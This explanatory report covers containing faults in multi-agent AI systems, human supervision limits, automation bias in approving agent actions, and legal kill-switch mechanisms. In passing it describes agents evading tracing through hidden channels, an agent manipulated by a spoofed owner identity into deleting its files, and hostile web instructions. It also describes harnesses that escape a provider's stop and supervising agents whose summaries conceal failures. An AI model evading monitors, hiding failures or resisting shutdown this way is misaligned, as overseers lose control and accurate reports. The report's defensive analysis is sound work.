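Airlock's estimates of lost work affect how much healthy work survives, but any complete cut blocks the protected effects. In the tests, these estimates were almost unrelated to the work actually lost, with a rank correlation of 0.13. One reason is that Airlock counted almost no loss from revoking an idle agent's credential, even if that agent had work to do later.

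### Fencing first, releasing afterwards

While the coordinator calculates, the payment agent could start a subagent or pass the false number to another component. Airlock therefore begins with more holds than it expects to need:

1. **Fence.** Airlock sends the chosen switches and labels every component that the contamination could still reach. The local daemons hold anything new that these components produce. If an effect is too close for the chosen switches to stop it reliably, Airlock also freezes every exit from the tainted components.
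2. **Confirm.** Each daemon applies its switches and replies with its current position in its journal. The coordinator reads every journal up to that position, updates the list of tainted components, and checks that no route to a protected effect is open.
3. **Release.** Airlock recalculates the cut and lifts the temporary holds it no longer needs, provided the remaining switches still block every route.

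Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no tainted component can cause a protected effect once the second step succeeds. The proof does not cover earlier effects. In their main tests, the second step succeeded a median of 0.18 seconds after the alert. The labels were essential. In a simplified model of the protocol, leaving out most of them let tainted effects through in 31 of 400 runs.

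### The smart-home experiments

One test used a smart-home service with three agents. A planner supplied a device schedule, an assistant answered users and switched a lamp, and an automation agent operated two other devices without reading the schedule. The researchers corrupted one entry in the schedule. In the late-alert version, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, the assistant had typically sent seven wrong lamp commands. The table shows what happened after the alert, averaged over five runs.

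| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Contaminated answers to users | Commands from the automation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut off the planner's future messages | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team, including the assistant | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
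| Airlock, optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the source had no effect because the assistant already had the schedule in its memory. Airlock stopped every wrong lamp command and left the automation agent running, but stopping the planner's team did as well as full quarantine here because the automation agent was not part of that team. The optimised cut kept the assistant replying, but none of its answers were correct, and a user might well prefer no answer.

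When the alert came early, the simplest response, blocking the schedule before the assistant read it, worked best and kept all 45 answers correct. Both versions of Airlock averaged 9 correct answers because each blocked the schedule in time in only one run out of five. The optimised cut's results also depended on how its settings valued contaminated answers. In a simulation where those answers had no value, it blocked the schedule every time and users received no wrong answers. When those answers counted as work worth keeping, users received 13,556 wrong ones.

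The meeting-room trials provide stronger evidence for the optimised cut. Agents running on several language models prepared rooms from a shared calendar that contained one corrupted booking. In every run with the fault, the model that read the booking accepted it. Without containment, the agents carried out 135 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert. With either version of Airlock, they carried out none. When the planner was the first to read the false booking, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered. The optimised cut let the assistant answer five correctly, because only the sixth concerned the affected room.

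### Comparison with existing controls

Zhan and colleagues also ran the same plans and faults through the built-in controls of Google's A2A protocol and LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. The last column shows the median share of at-risk healthy work that survived without being repeated.

| Control | Runs with no faulty effect after the alert | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
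| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| A2A, block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, block and resume | 6 of 18 | 68 points less than Airlock's cut, in matched runs |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier state | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Rolling back to an earlier state eventually allowed the unaffected work to finish, but it repeated 25 external actions. In a purchasing system, that could mean paying 25 invoices twice unless the bank gateway recognised the duplicates.

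Most of the benefit seems to come from the tracing. In 54 runs on EdgeCitadel, full quarantine, a simpler method that held only tainted files and effects, was also clean every time and kept a median of 94 per cent of the healthy work. Stopping every task downstream of the fault, whether or not it had used the faulty output, kept 38 per cent. The difference between the optimised cut and full quarantine was small enough to be due to chance. It was large only in ten runs where tainted components kept starting new tasks and taking unplanned actions. In those runs, the cut kept all the healthy work and full quarantine kept 54 per cent. Full quarantine is therefore a sensible default for most systems. These workflow tests used scripted workers instead of language models, and the alert always identified the true source.

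Other agent software offers similar controls to A2A and LangGraph. The next table follows Zhan and colleagues' reading of each product's documentation and code.

| Software | What an operator can stop | What can hold an action beforehand | What can be restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | One task at a time | Nothing the operator controls | Nothing |
| LangGraph | One run or several | A pause before or after a step | An earlier state, with later steps repeated |
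| AutoGen | A run | Approval of code, or a filter on messages | Saved state |
| CrewAI | Nothing directly, though time and step limits apply | A check before a tool call | A checkpoint, with later tasks repeated |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A run, at once or after the current turn | Approval of a tool call | Saved run or session |
| Model Context Protocol | A request or a task | Confirmation in the host program | Nothing |
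| Semantic Kernel | A group of agents working together | A filter on function calls or messages | Saved state |

An operator has to work out from the logs which components have used a faulty output, because none of these controls identifies them. The operator can then stop those components individually.

### What the tracing depends on

Airlock can trace a fault forward only if it starts from the right place. If the finance monitor flags only the suspicious transfer, Airlock has to search backward for the cause. In simulation, it ranked the true source first in 37 per cent of cases and in the top three in 97 per cent. In 36 tests on real computers, it always ranked the flagged component first and the true source second. Starting containment from the first-ranked component worked in 27 of those tests and failed in the nine where the source had also fed other branches. After an ambiguous alert,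 it is probably better to treat the whole shortlist as tainted and release components as people clear them.

The graph also depends on complete mediation, because it has no arrow for contamination that travels through an unrecorded channel. Zhan and colleagues assume that faults do not adapt to evade the system. This holds for a malfunctioning agent that repeats a wrong number, but not for one that hides information in an innocent-looking file or persuades a person to pass it on.

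Even a complete record of what each component read shows only where contamination could have spread. When three coding agents revised a document together, three writes of outdated text led Airlock to mark 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board as tainted. Airlock could not detect when an agent was reading a tainted entry to repair it, so Zhan and colleagues suggest letting people mark repaired material as clean.

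*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tries to narrow the record to what influenced an action, including cases where a text affects a decision without appearing in the result. In the paper's own test of 400 scenarios, its auditor, NeuroTaint, found 93.5 per cent of such influences, and 92.1 per cent of the influences it reported were real. NeuroTaint works after the event, so it can help with the investigation but cannot stop a payment.

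Tracing can also start before any alert. *SafeFlow* (2026) carries risk labels through the workflow and holds irreversible actions until it has checked the whole plan. This would catch some effects that occur before an alert, but it delays every irreversible action. Blocking the effects still leaves the false account number in the database, just as the assistant's memory in the smart-home test remained wrong. *PropGuard* (2026) finds such contaminated sources and repairs them, for instance by cleaning an agent's memory or running a tool again.

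### Handing over to something simpler

Airlock blocks actions, which helps only if inaction is safe. If Airlock quarantines the agent that cools a server room, something else has to take over the cooling.

The Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s for industrial control, pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified backup. A decision module, also verified, lets the complex controller run only while the backup could still take over safely.

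Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with sorting. One program sorts a list quickly but may contain errors, and another is slow but proven correct. A checker lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, change or delete any, and then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

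Commands to a machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha proposes allowing a command if the simple controller could still recover from the state that command would produce.

A state can be acceptable now and still be beyond recovery. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. A car that can brake at rate a from speed v, at distance D from the wall, is recoverable only if

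v² ≤ 2aD

The switch has to happen before the system crosses this boundary. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the margin, which is to multiply the fastest possible rate of change by the time between checks. Suppose a server room must not exceed 35°C, warms by 1°C per minute without cooling, and has a backup cooler that takes four minutes to start working. The room warms by 4°C in that time, so the highest recoverable temperature is 31°C. If the decision module reads the thermometer once a minute, the margin is 1°C, and the module should switch as soon as a reading exceeds 30°C. An alert at 34°C would come too late, although the room would still be within its limit.

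The same reasoning applies to systems that change in steps. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) defines the safety margin of such a system as the smallest number of hazardous states between normal operation and an accident. In the fraud, there are three hazardous states before the money is gone: the false number enters the database, the payment agent prepares a transfer, and the gateway submits it to the bank. This count slightly overstates the margin, because the company cannot recover from the third state. A fallback has to take over while the payment agent is still preparing the transfer.

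### Which AI components have a substitute?

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. The paper describes Simplex as separating capability from authority, meaning that the AI proposes actions and simpler software decides whether to allow them. The fallback does not have to do the AI's job. A drone that loses its AI planner can hover or abort its flight, and a car can brake.

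By that standard, several purchasing components have substitutes. An ordinary program could replace the payment agent for invoices that match an order and are payable to an account a person has confirmed, leaving the rest to the finance officer. A thermostat can replace an agent that adjusts cooling to save electricity. The research agent has only a partial substitute, a list of approved suppliers, which doesn't help when the company needs a part that none of them sells.

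A substitute must also be protected from the fault. Sha requires that errors in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs in time, and that it works properly under every fault the designers have allowed for. A payment program that reads the falsified supplier database fails the first condition and would pay the fraudster as the agent did, so it needs its own copy of the confirmed account numbers. The decision module needs similar protection, since *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee holds only if both the module and the safety controller run correctly.

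Nobody can define the recoverable region for much of what language models do. Engineers can calculate a braking distance, but not the point at which a contract negotiation or a literature review becomes impossible to rescue. Zheng and colleagues call this the specification bottleneck. They also warn that a formally correct check can rely on false information about the world, for example if the AI that describes the road has missed a pedestrian. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats adapting Simplex to language-model agents as an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI advice in industrial plants, keeps the separation between a model that proposes and an evaluator that decides, but does not claim the formal guarantee.

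### When halting is unsafe

A safe state is a condition in which a halted component or system causes no further harm. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can usually stop, but an ordinary aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its safe state may be flying in circles. A spacecraft may need a safe orbit.

In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up. Cutting the pilot's controls would not have stopped the dive. The system had to fly one manoeuvre, but it didn't need to be able to complete the mission.

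Hobbs and colleagues use the term recovery controller for a backup that handles the emergency and returns control as soon as possible. A reversionary controller takes over for the rest of the job, usually with lower performance. For an AI component, the choice between them depends on why the backup had to take over. If a cooling agent made one bad adjustment, a thermostat could bring the temperature down and hand control back. But if the agent is working from contaminated data, it would probably make the same mistake again, so the thermostat should keep control until someone has repaired the data.

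Switching too readily is also a problem, because the fallback is usually less capable. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes variants in which the safe and complex controllers exchange information to avoid unnecessary switches. This exchange needs care if the complex controller is an AI component, because it is another way a fault could reach the fallback.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) warns that giving each component its own fallback cannot ensure system-wide properties, because the components interact. Suppose one agent manages a server room's cooling and another manages the building's electricity. The cooling agent's fallback runs the coolers at full power, and the electricity agent's fallback caps consumption. Each fallback is safe alone, but if both agents fail together, the cap could shut down the coolers and the room would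 overheat. Engineers need to test the fallbacks in combination and decide which loads to exempt from the cap.

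## How many components can one person supervise well?

The fallbacks in the purchasing system leave the difficult cases to the finance officer and the maintenance manager. Two people can manage this for four components. A larger system could use a hierarchy, with one person supervising an agent that supervises fifty others. The fifty agents run into the same number of problems whoever supervises them, so this works only if the supervising agent settles nearly all of those problems correctly by itself.

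### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

Here NT is neglect time, how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. IE is interaction effort, roughly the time a person needs to get the robot working properly again. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) expresses the same estimate as neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. The ratio is the number of other robots a person can attend to while the first runs alone, and the "plus one" is the first robot.

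If a component can safely run alone for 20 minutes and each interaction takes 2 minutes, the fan-out is 20/2 + 1 = 11. The supervisor would have no free time, because eleven interactions fill the whole 22-minute cycle.

Crandall and colleagues present this number as an upper bound for identical, independent robots. For a mixed team, they check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. Suppose the payment agent can safely be left alone for only 5 minutes. The supervisor can complete two other interactions before returning to it, so the group can have only three components, even if the other two could run for an hour. The purchasing agents also aren't independent, because the payment agent works from the records agent's entries.

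Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target and into a dead end, so it looks effective until it has to turn back. They also found that people who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens the measured neglect time though the robot is no less capable. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic partly because their variables mix up the robot's ability and the person's behaviour. A research agent that has accepted a fraudster's quote may keep reporting good progress for hours. A company should therefore base neglect time on how soon a component could do harm, which may be well before the component asks for help.

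### Time spent waiting for a person

The basic formula assumes that the supervisor notices each problem immediately and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a vehicle waits for attention, WT:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

where IT is interaction time. A vehicle waits either because the person is busy with another one or because the person has not noticed the problem. With 20 minutes of neglect time and 2 minutes per interaction, even short waits make a large difference.

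| Average wait per problem | Components one person can supervise |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| 1 minute | 7 |
| 2 minutes | 6 |
| 4 minutes | 4 |
| 8 minutes | 3 |

Cummings and Mitchell measured such waits in a simulation of four drones attacking ground targets. Twelve people, most with some experience as pilots, each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The first showed the schedule as a table, the second drew it as a timeline, and the third also recommended changes to avoid busy periods. The fourth armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

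Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. In the harder session, including the waits cut the estimated fan-out by 36 per cent even with the most automated software, and by up to 67 per cent with other versions. The same cuts would reduce the 11 components in the example above to about 7 at best and fewer than 4 at worst.

The people who received recommendations did surprisingly badly. They became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones, and problems piled up. Only three people used each version, so the result may reflect those individuals more than the software. Cummings and Mitchell also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever the operator wasn't acting on it or on anything else, so time spent thinking could have been counted as a failure to notice.

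Problems that arise at random create queues even when the supervisor is alert. A standard queueing model, with the same averages but random variation in both times, gives an average wait of 4.3 minutes for 11 components and 1.7 minutes for 7. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Seventy per cent of 11 is a little under 8, so these findings also make seven a sensible limit.

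Shared faults are worse than separate ones because they leave no time between problems. If a corrupted price list affects all 11 components at once and the supervisor spends 2 minutes on each, the last one waits 20 minutes for attention. If the supervisor needs 5 minutes to understand and correct each component, the last one waits 50 minutes.

A backlog can also grow even when nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let its coding agent, Claude Code, work without asking permission for each action submit about 25 per cent more code changes. This is the company's own figure, and customers who choose the feature may differ from those who do not. A reviewer who already spends 90 per cent of the day checking changes would need about 112 per cent of the day to check 25 per cent more. The reviewer would then have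 to let some changes wait or read them less carefully.

### Out of the loop

A person who only watches a system gradually becomes less able to take it over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. These include handling failures, which takes more skill than normal running. Yet operators who rarely control the plant lose skill and find it hard to recall knowledge they don't use.

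Bainbridge also questions whether people can monitor a system effectively. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Requiring operators to write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

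Operators who take over also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The finance officer has no such period when an agent sends him an urgent payment request, so he knows only what is in the request.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* calls this loss of awareness and skill out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity, citing Endsley and Kiris (1995). Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored knowledge, and then let the system fail. Low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People lost less awareness when they had more control over how they worked with the system.

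Another experiment suggests that the last step is a good one for people to keep. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) had people track a moving object and monitor a display by hand while a computer helped with a third task, targeting. People responded faster on the monitoring task when they made the final decision to release the weapon than when the computer located the target, identified it and released the weapon. This supports putting an approval gate at the payment itself, but *Human Performance Consequences* reports mixed results from the few systematic studies of partial automation.

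Better routine performance can hide the problem. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, a review, describes an experiment by Marquez and Cummings in which people planning routes performed better when the computer proposed one, but knew significantly less about the situation. The same review cites a meta-analysis of automation that summed up the effect as "the higher they are, the further they fall".

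### Approving without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's recommendation instead of checking it. It differs from approval fatigue, in which a reviewer becomes less careful after answering many requests, but in practice both lead the reviewer to click "approve".

Anthropic measured this in a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. Anthropic gave the same commands to its auto mode, which uses a model to decide whether an action may go ahead. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

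| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the commands and auto mode blocked 89 per cent. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total only to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of those it caught. Six is a small number, but these results don't suggest that the testers were good at finding the commands auto mode missed.

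Fatigue explains only part of this result, because the testers let most dangerous commands through even early in a session. They blocked about 17 per cent then and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Some testers may have trusted the agent, and others may not have read or understood the request, but the study cannot separate these causes.

These figures would change the earlier calculation of which approval gates are worth having. Reviewing a payment was worth €70 if the finance officer caught 70 per cent of errors. If the officer caught 13.6 per cent, each review would be worth about €14, and at 5 per cent it would be worth €5, which is less than the €7 a review costs.

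A finance officer who knows his suppliers may do much better than a hired tester who is working in unfamiliar code and has less to lose from a mistake. Anthropic was also testing its own product just before making it the default. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant requests produce unsafe behaviour but points out that auto mode still misses 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

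### How people supervise agents at work

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests probably concern harmless commands, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless. But Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

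Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

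Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy from approving each action to watching and stepping in, while The Decoder, a news site, concludes that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The figures could also arise without anyone becoming more watchful. If all interruptions came from sessions without approvals, and people interrupted those sessions at a constant rate, doubling the share of such sessions would raise interruptions from 5 to 10 per cent. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

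People supervise the individual steps of complex tasks less than those of simple ones. Among tool calls that Anthropic's business customers make through its API, 87 per cent of those for the simplest tasks have some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent for the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as tasks get longer. It used Claude to classify the calls, and customers may review the work later in ways that Anthropic cannot see.

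Agents also stop on their own. Claude Code stops to ask the user a question more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, and on hard tasks it asks questions more often than people interrupt it. This makes supervision less work, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The research agent would have had no reason to ask about a fraudulent quote that looked genuine.

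### One agent in charge of fifty

Suppose each of the fifty agents needs 2 minutes of attention after every 20 minutes of work. Together they raise about 136 problems an hour, enough work for four and a half people. To keep one person busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, the supervising agent has to settle about 85 per cent of the problems itself. If the person also needs 3 minutes to understand each remaining case, that share rises to 94 per cent.

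At that rate, the supervising agent resolves about 128 problems an hour. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, the person will miss about ten mistakes in an eight-hour day. Adding a supervising agent can make the workload manageable for one person, but that person's control over the fifty agents then depends on the supervising agent passing on the right cases.

Those cases are also the hardest. In Claude Code's auto mode, manual approvals return after the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A person who has approved nothing for hours then has to judge actions that the check has repeatedly blocked. This is an example of Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks.

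Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. They propose dividing the work among people who correct individual outputs as they appear, people who look for patterns over days or weeks, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. In the fifty-agent system, the finance officer could handle urgent payments while someone in IT studies which kinds of problem the supervising agent settles badly. Under this division, one person doesn't have to do both jobs at once, though the framework doesn't give a safe number of components.

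### What a summary hides

The person above the supervising agent mostly sees its summaries. Moore writes that in any hierarchy, leaders can lose track of what is happening below them if they receive too little information, and are overwhelmed if they receive too much. A summary has to leave things out, and these may include what the person needs.

Summaries often omit the source of a fact. A supervisor who reads "Twelve quotes received, best price €38" cannot tell that the best price came from an address the company had never dealt with. Averages can also make a serious fault look small. If 49 agents work correctly and one sends every payment to the wrong account, the success rate is still 98 per cent.

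Bainbridge warns that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it, so that operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. She recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. A supervising agent hides failures in the same way when it restarts a failing subagent eight times and then reports "task complete". The person overseeing it learns nothing about the eight failures, which might have shown that a supplier's website was feeding the subagent hostile instructions.

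The supervising agent may also share the error. If it treats the fraudulent quote as genuine, nothing would prompt it to mention the new account number. A longer or more honest summary would not help, because it would be based on the same error.

The control layer can supply some of the missing facts from its own records. Ordinary code can count restarts and refused actions, list every payment to a new account, and show when a component last made progress. These entries should appear in the report even if the supervising agent would leave them out. The person also needs a way to open any component's trajectory without going through the supervising agent.

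Random inspection can find faults that neither the summary nor the fixed entries mention. Someone who reads the records of 5 of the 50 agents each day has a 10 per cent chance of checking a particular faulty agent on any one day, and a 65 per cent chance over ten working days. This is much too slow to stop a payment, but it can reveal a fault that has been costing the company money for weeks, provided the reader recognises it.

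### Remedies and their evidence

Some evidence supports asking people fewer, better questions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans, although many may reject them because of preferences, not because they spotted a danger. Cursor, which makes coding software, reports that its automated review interrupts users in only about 7 per cent of conversations. Fewer interruptions leave more time for each decision, but this figure does not measure how many harmful actions the review let through.

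The evidence that clearer displays help is weaker. In the drone simulation, the time people took to deal with a problem did not differ significantly between the graphical timeline and the plain table, though the groups were very small. *Cognitive effects* describes how researchers have tried using a short replay of recent events and a timeline with bookmarks to help drone operators regain awareness after an interruption. A similar replay could show the finance officer where an account number came from before he approves a payment. Any aid also has to save more effort than it adds. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer advice made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's advice too.

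Bainbridge makes a stronger case for practice. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift or, where this is impractical, training them on a simulator. The finance officer could process a few invoices from start to finish each week, including the telephone check, and rehearse pausing the payment agent. Rehearsal cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies as well as specific responses. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little experience from normal work.

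Planted test cases can show whether reviewers are paying attention. A company could occasionally insert a fake payment request with a suspicious account number, block the payment in software, and tell the officer afterwards. The results would gradually replace the guess that he catches 70 per cent of errors with a measured rate, but a precise estimate would take many cases. If he caught 14 of 20 planted requests, his true rate could still be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent.

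It is less certain whether planted cases also keep people alert. Anthropic used them to measure its testers and did not test whether repeated exposure made the testers more careful. Bainbridge considers it a mistake to raise the rate of computer failure artificially, because operators will stop trusting the system. A company can reduce that risk by telling the officer that a case was a test as soon as they have answered it, and by keeping tests out of the records it uses to judge the agents' reliability.

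## Who may order a stop, and how is the ability to stop tested?

A company's finance officer can halt its payment agent because the company runs it. He has no such power over the language model the agent calls, the cloud servers the agent runs on, or the bank that carries out its transfers. Other firms run these, so the company needs to know in advance who controls each part and who may order them to use that control.

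### Six places to stop an agent

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, identifies at least six places where someone can halt a running agent system. The table applies them to the purchasing system, assuming the company rents both the model and the servers.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a stop there does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Ends new output | Tool calls the model has already requested |
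| Connections to tools | The company | Cuts off the bank or the mail server | The agent, which may try another route |
| The server running the harness | The company or its cloud provider | Ends the loop | A copy of the harness that starts elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | Ends answers to all requests | The harness, which may switch to another model |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds computing power | Equipment already in use, because export controls cover only its acquisition |
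| The power supply | Data centre or utility | Shuts down the equipment | Effects elsewhere, while the logs may be corrupted |

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, points out that a harness can switch to another provider's model when it loses access to the first. A company might add this feature to survive outages, but it would also defeat a stop by the model provider. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee a stop, which may be true of a harness that a hostile person can copy anywhere. The purchasing company, however, knows where its own harness runs and can cut that harness off from the bank.

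Perez argues that a stop also depends on who may order it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. In the purchasing fraud, the maintenance manager's doubts about the quote would have no effect unless she could make someone pause the payment.

A company should name the person who must stop a component, and a deputy for when that person is away, because giving everyone the power to stop it does not ensure that anyone will. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. Any of the riders could have pressed the marked button, but no particular person was required to.

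A system may also obey the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The control layer should check who is giving the order, since an agent can be persuaded to accept a false identity.

IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* describes a dispute that many companies will face over whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer decides when to stop AI built into business software. The vendor can see misuse across many customers, while the customer knows which orders are urgent and what a stoppage would cost. It seems sensible to let either stop the part it controls and require both to agree before work resumes. TechTarget advises customers to settle these powers in their vendor contracts, even before any law requires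 it.

Without binding agreements, cooperation depends on goodwill. When security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together against the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez therefore proposes that every party whose help would be needed for a stop agree to a binding plan before deployment.

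### What European law requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let human overseers interrupt a system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider builds this capability, and the deployer (the organisation using the system) assigns the overseers.

This duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so a system that buys pump seals would probably fall outside it.

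Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the public authority. Perez objects that the deployer judges for itself whether the risk exists, often using information the provider wrote.

Public authorities can order a recall, which under the Act can include disabling a system's use, and the European Commission can require a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model. No public authority may operate the stop button that Article 14 requires. The Act doesn't define a safe state or say who may restart a system. It covers notifications in more detail than coordinated action. Providers may have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but some cases have shorter limits.

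Legal responsibility can also move away from the firm that has technical control. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider, even if the original developer still runs the model. The developer must then give the new provider reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that this duty mainly concerns proving compliance with the Act, not stopping the system.

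Perez examined forty laws, standards and corporate policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those, the EU AI Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam, apply to systems in operation. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, so it is unclear which of them should take the lead. Vietnam's law gives developers, providers and public agencies powers or duties to suspend a system after a serious incident. Perez considers its allocation of responsibility the most complete among the national laws he studied.

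### Proposals in the United States and Britain

The US government has already forced AI models offline without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass the government had cited and restored access in stages. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

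Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argues that the government had to improvise with a trade measure that offered no intermediate options. On 23 July, he and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to create such options (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026).

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would cover systems that were developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned the company offering them at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider whether to require milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability,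 or moving dependent operations to a backup.

The Secretary could order such a stop after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The government would then verify this by audit, inspection or other means. A company that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

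A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the stop would remain in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to court. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for resuming service.

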